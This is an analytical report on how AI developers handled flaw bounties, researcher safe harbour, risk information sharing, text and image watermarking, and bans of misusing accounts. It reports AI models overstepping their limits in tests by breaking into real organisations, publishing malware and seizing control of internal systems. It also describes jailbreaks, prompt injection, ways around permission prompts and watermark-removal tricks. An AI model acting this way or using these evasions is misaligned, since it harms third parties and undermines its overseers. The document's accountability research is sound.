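OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI all pay outsiders for some reports of flaws in their products. But their programmes open to the public mostly cover the software around a model, and the largest known rewards for defeating a model's safeguards go to researchers the company has approved. It is much harder to tell how often developers fix the flaws outsiders report. Developers have also kept their promise to join bodies that could share information about risks, but those bodies publish very little about what their members exchange. In the best-documented case of one developer learning from another, in the summer of 2026, the information came from public announcements.

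### What companies promised about flaw reports

In the White House text, companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounties. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws and report them privately.

Wang and colleagues scored the two halves of this promise as separate indicators. That is a sensible way to measure how much a company does, but the promise joins the halves with "or", so a company needed to do only one to keep it. Eight of the sixteen signatories had at least one of the two points at the end of 2024, so there was public evidence that half were keeping the promise, which is better than the average score of 34% suggests.

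The promise is also modest, because a company can keep it without fixing any flaws, or replying to the researcher, or agreeing not to sue. xAI never signed the White House text, so its programme doesn't count as evidence that it kept or broke this promise.

### Which flaws developers pay for

Flaws in AI systems include ordinary security bugs, which might let a stranger read someone else's chats, and jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards. A model can also misbehave when it acts for a user. In a prompt injection attack, for example, text planted on a web page can hijack an AI agent and make it hand over private data.

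On the public evidence, OpenAI has the broadest open programme of the six. In March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty to its older bounty for security bugs (OpenAI, 2026). The new bounty covers prompt injection attacks that work at least half the time, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. OpenAI decides the size of the rewards, which go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

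That programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them, and in 2026 it turned one into a continuing private programme on biological risks. It also doubled that programme's reward to $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that gets the model to answer all of OpenAI's biosafety questions.

Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Its public bounty covers infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations. Anyone can report jailbreaks to a separate email address. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The program started with researchers from an earlier round, and others could apply.

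There is less evidence on the other four, and some of it is older. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that Google accepted reports of several kinds of attack on models but excluded jailbreaks, and that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues. A year later, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", so Meta seems to have widened their scope. In its security notice, xAI tells people to report product bugs through a paid programme and jailbreaks by email.

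| Developer | What the open programme covers | Where a jailbreak goes | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bugs, hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of company information, evasion of bans | Private programmes | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Infrastructure and code | An email address, or a separate bounty by application | 2025 and May 2026 |
| Google | Prompt attacks, extraction of training data, manipulation or theft of models | Excluded | July 2025 |
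| Meta | Privacy and security bugs, later also some catastrophic risks | Unclear | July 2025 and July 2026 |
| Microsoft | AI systems, in some form | Unclear | End of 2024 |
| xAI | Product security | An email address | Notice valid until June 2026 |

There are decent reasons to keep jailbreaks out of an open bounty. People find trivial ones all the time, such as getting a model to use rude language, which is OpenAI's example. Jailbreaks are also harder to fix cleanly than a line of faulty code. But the White House text includes "unsafe behaviors" among the weaknesses it covers, and a stranger who finds a serious jailbreak often has only an email address, with no promise of payment. The private programmes for biological and other weapons do cover the failures that would matter most, so OpenAI and Anthropic have kept this promise, though mainly for people they already know.

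### Legal protection for researchers

Testing safeguards often means breaking a developer's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws.

In another 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a larger group led by Shayne Longpre asked developers to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. The group had found companies' policies on bounties and outside research unclear and uneven. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors, added three proposals: a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a way to pass each report on to every company it might affect.

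Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is a step towards a broader scope. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard legal "safe harbor" for AI research. CyberScoop reports that companies that adopt it commit to refraining from legal action and to supporting researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised research. This is needed partly because the US Justice Department's 2022 policy change to protect good-faith hackers may not cover all AI research.

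Anthropic has adopted these protections only in part. Its older disclosure programme, which Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports in May, carried HackerOne's general safe harbour for security research, but HackerOne's record shows no entry for the AI version. The record of the bounty programme that replaced it has no entry for either. The missing entries don't show that Anthropic refused these protections, and it has written its own safe harbour, which promises no legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. It doesn't promise to leave the researcher's account open. Because jailbreaks are outside the current programme, it is also unclear whether the safe harbour covers someone who finds one and emails it to Anthropic, the situation that most worried Longpre's group.

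Under the wording of May 2026, Anthropic also decides, "in our sole determination", who has acted in good faith. This came up in practice in October 2026, in the dispute over Cathedral's break-in to Anthropic's business systems. Although a company can't sensibly promise immunity to everyone who breaks in, this wording lets the company embarrassed by a finding decide whether the researcher deserves protection. A researcher who expects a dispute might reasonably decide not to look for flaws.

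### Repair and publication

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and, if it decides the flaw is real, to take appropriate steps promptly, as far as feasible. It supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to disclose nothing until they have its written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, so a company could use them to delay publication indefinitely by staying silent, though this weakness is not evidence that Anthropic does so.

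Outsiders can see at least one sign of repair. In its bounty rules, Anthropic told researchers that it was working on a general fix for ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, which is meant to ask the user before running a command. A general fix is good engineering, but Anthropic warned that it would probably close further reports of this kind as duplicates. Because it pays only for the first report of a flaw, whoever finds the next bypass will probably not be paid.

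In the other example, UK AISI, a government tester, reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it planned to examine those transcripts as well. This suggests Anthropic took the report seriously enough to plan a review, but it doesn't show that Anthropic fixed the problem.

All six companies should be labelled "unknown" on whether they fix the flaws outsiders report, which is a separate question from whether they have a reporting programme. Calculating a repair rate would require knowing how many valid reports each company received, how many of those flaws it fixed and how long the fixes took. Programme rules and a few visible fixes don't provide those figures.

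### Joining a forum and sharing information

Companies separately promised in 2023 to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous abilities, safety risks and attempts to get round safeguards. They also promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards. Under the commitment's wording, this forum "can facilitate" information sharing but isn't required to.

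All sixteen signatories kept their promise to join a forum by joining the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues couldn't establish that members shared information about risks there. They gave only seven companies a further point for belonging to a forum that does share such information. Six of the seven were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

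Even those six points were generous, because the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, after the scorecard's cut-off. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had earlier tried out briefings that alerted researchers at other member companies to several jailbreaking vulnerabilities that Anthropic published and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. These exchanges are documented, but they concerned material that the companies were making public anyway.

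The 2025 agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts;
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary and restricted to members, which leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer. The Forum reported in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that it had used the sharing agreement to develop guidance on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. It did not say how many exchanges had taken place or give an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. It planned a trial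 of sharing with non-members.

The agreement is not public, as a commenter notes in the discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check whether or how the Forum enforces it. Some secrecy is sensible, since malicious users would want a list of working jailbreaks, but a yearly count of the jailbreaks shared would not reveal how they work. Outsiders currently can't distinguish a member that shares one minor jailbreak a year from one that shares everything it finds.

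One exchange that did become public protects the companies' business at least as much as anyone's safety. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were pooling methods through the Forum for catching Chinese developers who copy their models by training on the models' answers. This suggests that rivals can share sensitive information quickly when all of them stand to lose.

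At first, there was even less evidence that developers shared information with governments. At the end of 2024, the only evidence was OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements. Meta argued that it had met the commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Three more developers have since signed testing agreements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that exchanges beyond such agreements "may be informal, ongoing". Informal briefings can be very useful to officials, but they usually leave no evidence that could count towards a developer's score.

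### The chain of disclosures in summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face during a test. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude had reached the open internet from a test environment connected with Irregular, an outside testing company, and had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

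In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The incidents went back to April, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, so this is a clear case of one company's openness helping another find a problem it didn't know it had.

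Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other developers to search their own records. On 5 August Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, again after a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The timing and the shared contractor make it likely that Anthropic's findings led to Meta's, although Meta didn't say so in the statement Reuters quotes.

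Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic kept looking, and by September had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January. The company had missed it for seven months, including in its first review.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each admitted to accidentally letting the AI graders used in training see a model's private reasoning, which could teach the model to write reasoning that pleases the grader. OpenAI discovered its error with its own detection system, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and there is no evidence that Anthropic's admission led OpenAI to build that system.

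According to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, OpenAI's agents gained administrative control of the company's internal systems before they attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI discovered this when the agents caused an outage on 4 July. Seizing control of a developer's network fits the Forum's category of worrying capabilities well. No other member has said that OpenAI told it at the time, and Anthropic dates its own review to the public announcement 17 days after the outage. The Forum's agreement is voluntary, so OpenAI could have withheld the information until then without breaking it.

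## Do developers mark AI-generated content?

The largest developers now mostly mark AI-made images and sound, as they promised in 2023. This commitment had the highest average score in Wang and colleagues' scorecard, at 92%, or 83.9% without the automatic passes. But the marks often don't reach the people who see the content. No company promised the White House that it would mark text.

### What the promise leaves out

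The White House commitment to mark AI-generated content, and to provide tools that recognise the marks, covers only "audio or visual content". A mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

The commitment exempts content that people can easily tell from reality, and content they would recognise as coming from a company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It has no deadline and applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its marking method. A company that took three years to build a watermark could release unmarked image generators in the meantime without clearly breaking the commitment.

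OpenAI broke no White House pledge when it decided not to release a watermark for ChatGPT's text, although people often cite the decision as a broken promise. Some of the confusion goes back to the original announcement, when DW's *AI* reported that the companies would mark text as well, even though the same article quotes a White House official saying the commitment was about audio and visual content. Google's marking of Gemini's text likewise doesn't count toward keeping the pledge. The two decisions are still worth comparing because the companies had similar technology and neither had to use it.

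### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a list of candidates with different probabilities. When several candidates are suitable, a random number determines which one it picks. A watermark replaces some of this randomness with a pattern that only someone with a secret key can check.

In the simplest version, the generator uses the key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two halves, then makes words in one half slightly more likely. The split looks random and changes with each new word. The detector uses the key to reconstruct each split and counts how many words in the text come from the favoured half. It doesn't need the prompt or the model.

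Suppose a passage has 200 words. By chance, about 100 of them would be favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, then

z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2

The count is 4.2 standard deviations above chance. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

The mark is harder to detect in short texts. In a 40-word passage with the same share of favoured words, the detector counts 26 of them, compared with the 20 expected in unmarked text, and z is only 1.9. About one unmarked passage in 25 would score at least that high.

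Predictable text has a similar effect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, where the word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect it. If only 60 of the 200 words involve a real choice, 65% of those come from the favoured half, and the other 140 split evenly, the expected total from the favoured half is 109 and z is about 1.3. Mathematics and much computer code are hard to mark for this reason.

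Editing weakens the watermark most, because whether a word counts as favoured depends on the words before it. Suppose each split depends on one preceding word and somebody replaces every fourth word. Each replacement disturbs two positions, its own and the next, so half of the words are now favoured only as often as chance predicts. The expected count falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.1, just below the 2.3 needed to keep false positives to 1%. If each split depends on the four preceding words, the same edit disturbs every position and leaves nothing to detect.

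Someone who wants to remove the mark has even easier methods. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson mentions translating the text into another language and back, or asking the model to put emojis between the words and then deleting them. The emoji trick works because the generator made its splits with the emojis in place, so the detector reconstructs different splits once they are gone. The United Nations University (UNU) describes a more selective attack that rewrites only the words where the model had the most freedom and keeps the meaning intact.

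Goedecke (2026) is pessimistic, titling his piece *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. Aaronson is more hopeful about newer methods that mark the underlying concepts instead of the words, though he doesn't expect any method to be foolproof. A removable watermark can still catch people who don't bother to remove it, which may include a lot of students. It is much less useful against an organised disinformation campaign.

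### Google's tournament

Making some words more likely can lower the quality of the writing. In 2022, Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on the problem at OpenAI, proposed a scheme that avoids this by leaving the model's probabilities alone and changing only the source of the randomness. However, some schemes of this sort always choose the same next word when the key and the preceding words are the same, so repeated requests produce less varied answers.

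Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each word through a knockout tournament. After the words "The weather today was cold and", the generator might draw eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and get "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "windy" once. The key and the preceding words give each word a score of 0 or 1 for the first round. The candidates pair off, the higher score wins, and a random draw settles ties. The four winners play a second round with new scores, and the last two play a third. The winner goes into the text. A working system uses more rounds and calculates the odds directly instead of drawing every candidate.

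To check a passage, the detector computes the score of each word in it. The scores average about 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because high-scoring words tend to win the tournament. Averaged over all possible keys, each word still appears as often as it would without the watermark. An obscure word almost never enters the tournament, and if all eight candidates are "Mathematica", the tournament can only pick that word.

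Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in October 2024, with a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses. The company gave some users watermarked answers and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for ordinary answers. According to Anthropic's summary, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and raters in a separate controlled study saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that the watermark didn't make Gemini's answers noticeably worse. The ratings don't measure how often a detector would recognise an answer after a user had edited it.

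### Why OpenAI waited and Google didn't

OpenAI could have released a text watermark well before 2026. According to Aaronson, his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the scheme, but the company's leaders decided against using it, mostly because they feared customers would dislike it and switch to a model without one.

Internal surveys that the Wall Street Journal obtained support this account. Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's report that people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one in a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023. But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

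OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it called its method "highly accurate" and said it withstood local changes such as paraphrasing. But it said bad actors would find it "trivial" to get round the method by translating the text, rewriting it with another model or using a trick much like Aaronson's emojis. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language, and pointed out that even a low false-positive rate produces many false accusations at scale. At a rate of 1%, for example, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100.

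These problems are real, but Google faced all of them and still deployed a watermark. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes an October 2024 statement that SynthID-Text in Gemini was, to Google's knowledge, the first text watermark deployed "at scale". Google dealt with the risk of false accusations by tightly restricting who could use the detector. That also meant Gemini's users had little to fear from the watermark, which may be why Google could deploy it. Aaronson's academic colleagues, who wanted to check students' essays, got little benefit, and he mostly refers them to Pangram, a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks.

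OpenAI could have restricted its detector in the same way, which would have eased the worry about non-native speakers. Its public reasons better explain why it might have withheld a public detector than why it didn't mark the text at all. Fear of losing customers more fully explains the decision not to mark text, and it also fits what happened when European law required every provider to mark it.

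### Text watermarks arrive in 2026

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, and that it would add the mark to older models over the following months. It said it was doing this to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic says the mark applies worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to one region.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermarking method called textGrain, introduced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, mark eligible text by default only in the EU. API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some models. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company has not said whether it will make the watermark the default elsewhere.

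Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, explained the idea to 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the odds stay even across all keys. But with any one key, entropy, a measure of randomness, falls from 1 bit to about 0.88. textGrain's designers set a limit on this loss, which lets them balance the strength of the signal against the variety of the answers.

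OpenAI published detection rates at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The figures below come from 樊 and from Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

| Passage | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens on psychology, unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens on psychology, unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, unedited | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
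| The same, with 25% replaced | 17% |

Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 words. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics. A student who swaps one word in four would usually escape detection, so OpenAI's old worry about evasion was justified. This also makes its 2024 claim that its earlier method withstood paraphrasing seem overstated, unless that method was much more robust than textGrain. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the bad figures. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published no error rates for its watermark by mid-August.

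Mistral presented its own method on 2 December. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% with 0.1% false positives. This false positive rate is stricter than OpenAI's 1%, but the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable unless both companies tested similar passages.

### Marks on images, audio and video

Images are easier to mark because they contain a lot of detail that nobody notices. Developers attach provenance data in a standard format called C2PA, which records the tool that made a file and how someone edited it. They also embed watermarks, such as SynthID, in the pixels or the sound itself.

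Each method covers a weakness of the other. Provenance data carries more information and is hard to forge, but uploads, screenshots and file format changes can remove it, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. A watermark survives more of these but usually carries little information beyond where the content came from.

The table shows what four developers do, based on their own statements, InfoQ (2026) and Information Age.

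| Developer | Images, audio and video | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID on most output | SynthID-Text in Gemini |
| OpenAI | C2PA on images since 2024; SynthID on images since May 2026 and on supported audio since July 2026 | On by default in the EU since October 2026; optional for API customers |
| Anthropic | C2PA data on supported image files | Announced in August 2026, worldwide |
| Meta | C2PA data, among other marks | Has agreed to the EU's rules |

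OpenAI's record on the White House promise is good for images and weaker for sound. It began adding C2PA data to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024. That May it opened applications for a detection tool, initially to research labs and journalism nonprofits. In OpenAI's own tests, the tool identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that weren't AI-made. However, it attributed 5–10% of other companies' AI images to OpenAI. The public got a checking tool in May 2026, nearly three years after the promise. The White House text doesn't require the tool to be public, so it is fair to say that OpenAI kept the promise for images.

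OpenAI took longer to mark audio. It watermarked audio from Voice Engine, a voice-copying model offered only in a limited preview, but didn't announce marks for audio from ChatGPT and the API until 31 July 2026. Whether this counts as late depends on what the exemption for assistants' default voices covers. A listener might recognise ChatGPT's standard voice in the app, but probably not when it narrates a video. OpenAI seems to have partly kept this commitment in the years before July 2026.

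Independent tests have found less marking than the companies' announcements suggest. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in only 19 (38%). Visible labels for deepfakes were rarer, at 18%. Many of the generators came from companies that had never signed the White House promise, so these figures don't measure how often signatories broke it, but they do show how easily someone could get an unmarked image.

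Marks can also disappear between the generator and the viewer. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms. The file carried C2PA data, but only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that several large platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-made posts in its audit.

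The developer that made the content may have kept its promise in all these cases, since the White House text requires a mark but doesn't require platforms to read it. That excuse is weaker for Google and Meta, which run some of the largest platforms and had promised to help develop a common system for identifying AI content. Both audits predate May 2026, when OpenAI added SynthID to its images, so marks may survive uploads more often now, but they still don't help viewers if the platform never checks for them.

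OpenAI also requires users who want a visible mark on an image to ask for it in the prompt, according to its help page.

### What the law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the EU market before that date had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). That extension has only just ended, so it is too early to calculate a compliance rate.

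A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. OpenAI backed it in June in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), and Anthropic says it was one of around 190 signatories. The code excludes text under 200 tokens, as UNU notes, so it doesn't cover most chat replies and social media posts of ordinary length.

The Act also exempts text that a model has only proofread. Stan objects that Claude's watermark marks such text anyway, while an article written entirely by AI can appear without a label. Anthropic replies that a few corrections usually contain too little signal to detect. The article can appear without a label because the Act requires providers to add a machine-readable mark, which a reader may never see.

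OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after the rule took effect, but began marking ChatGPT's text only in October. Ball says that models launched after 2 August had to mark their output from the first day. If that is right, and if Europeans could use Astra in ChatGPT from its launch, OpenAI was late. But Article 50(2) refers to AI systems, and OpenAI could argue that the system is ChatGPT, which had been on the market for years. No regulator appears to have ruled on this, so the outcome is "unknown".

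California's rules are narrower. The AI Transparency Act, a separate law from SB 53, requires generators with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and gave large platforms until 2027 to begin showing users the provenance data in files. The law leaves out text. Aaronson had hoped California would include it, because a rule binding every developer would have removed the fear of losing customers to a rival that didn't mark its text.

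### Who can check the marks?

Anyone can now upload an image or audio file to OpenAI's checking tool, but only approved researchers and expert organisations can use its text detector. OpenAI decides each application separately and has cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives as a reason for restricting access. Anthropic promised in August to offer a detection API soon but was still working out the details. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the European law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

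Restricting access to the text detector is defensible as long as replacing 25% of the words with synonyms can hide a watermark and 1% of human texts may trigger the detector. A teacher who pasted in an essay could easily treat a positive result as proof of cheating, when at most it suggests that the model wrote or edited some of the text. A negative result is even less informative. But the restriction also makes it hard for outsiders to measure how often ChatGPT's text carries the watermark that OpenAI says it adds.

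Even if every company made its detector public, people would still have to try many of them. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model and mark its output with their own keys. Someone who found a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors. A study for the European Commission (2026) therefore includes interoperability, or whether a single detector could work across providers, among its tests of marking methods. OpenAI has moved in that direction by using Google's SynthID for images, but the two companies mark text with different methods, and a detector for one can't read the other's mark.

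## Do developers enforce their rules on how models may be used?

Developers regularly ban customers who break their usage policies. By October 2025, OpenAI alone had reported acting against more than 40 networks of accounts. But nobody knows how much rule-breaking goes unnoticed, so the bans don't show how often developers enforce their rules. The record on military use is clearer. OpenAI, Google and Meta relaxed their rules on it between January 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic refused to drop two limits in 2026 and lost its business with the US Defense Department.

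A developer that reliably bans Russian propagandists might still give way when its own government objects to a rule. Banning a propagandist's account takes some staff time and perhaps loses the developer a $20 subscription, while refusing a government can lose it a large contract. A developer can avoid both losses by rewriting the rule instead of enforcing it.

### How enforcement works

Developers try to block some people from using their models at all. OpenAI, for example, blocks access from China and North Korea, though people can get around this with a VPN, which hides their location.

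The next barriers are automatic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, describes those in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. These barriers can also block legitimate customers. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked out a fix.

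Human investigators then look for patterns across many conversations, because a single request rarely proves much. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for building blocks, such as code for extracting passwords saved in a browser, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Investigators linked the accounts to criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In another case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

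OpenAI disabled the accounts in both cases. It also shared technical clues about the Russian-speaking group with other companies, which matters because a banned user can go to a competitor. OpenAI had shut down one influence operation in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed another linked to the same people. OpenAI said it made the connection thanks to Anthropic's detailed public report.

### Cases against state-linked users

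Developers began publishing reports of this kind in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts used by five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Such reports are now routine.

In November 2025 Anthropic described the most serious case so far, in which a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and split the attack into steps that looked harmless on their own. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent about ten days mapping it, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. It enforced its rules, but only after the hackers had broken into a few of their targets.

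Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed groups from more than twenty countries had used Gemini, and that Iranian groups used it most. That November it described a China-linked hacker who got past Gemini's refusals by claiming to be in a hacking contest. Google said it had disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

Microsoft has also gone to court. In 2025 it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a criminal network that used stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and sold that access to others who made sexual images of celebrities. Banning the accounts would have helped little, since they belonged to the victims of the theft.

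OpenAI has published several enforcement cases in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, in February. The same month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI an unusually good view of those operations. In August, OpenAI banned accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

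OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Both used VPNs, so OpenAI's block on China did not keep them out. Most of the posts got little or no response.

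OpenAI had its own reasons to publicise the June case. The first campaign attacked the data centres OpenAI depends on, and social media accounts connected with the second spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and OpenAI admitted that neither campaign had much effect. But companies choose which cases to publish, and the ones above involve criminals and rivals of the United States, whom an American company can ban without losing an important customer.

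### Why bans don't give an enforcement rate

An enforcement rate is the number of violations a developer acted on divided by the number that occurred. The threat reports provide only part of the first number and don't provide the second. Forty networks in twenty months could be most of the organised misuse of ChatGPT or a tiny share of it. Similarly, a rise in bans could mean that the developer is catching more of the violators or that more people are breaking the rules.

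Developers don't have the second number either. OpenAI says a meaningful share of activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or part of an attack, such as translating a text or modifying code. People also spread their work over several companies' models. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of how someone uses any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

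OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. To calculate that ratio, OpenAI must have estimated how much scamming happens on ChatGPT, although it may have counted only the scams it could recognise.

A developer could better estimate what share of violations it catches by hiring testers to open accounts and break the rules in realistic ways, then counting how many its investigators caught. Shops and airports test their security this way. The result would cover only the kinds of misuse the testers thought of, but the total number of violations would be known. Many individual bans are well documented, but until developers publish something similar, how consistently they enforce their usage policies is unknown.

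### Rules for models that anyone can download

All these methods depend on the customer using the developer's own service. When people run a model themselves from published weights, the developer can't inspect their prompts or cut off their access.

Meta's policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese institutions, including two under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early version of Llama into a tool for military intelligence. The researchers had described the tool, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its rules, but also called the role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI.

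Meta may have been right that the old model made little difference to the Chinese military, but it could do little about the breach of its licence. It could condemn the researchers or, in theory, sue them, but it couldn't take the model back. It also learned of the breach only because the researchers published a paper, which people who misuse a model don't usually do.

Downloadable models also weaken other developers' enforcement. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI noted that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run on local machines. A propagandist banned by OpenAI can switch to one of these models, and no company will see how they use it.

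### When Grok broke xAI's rules

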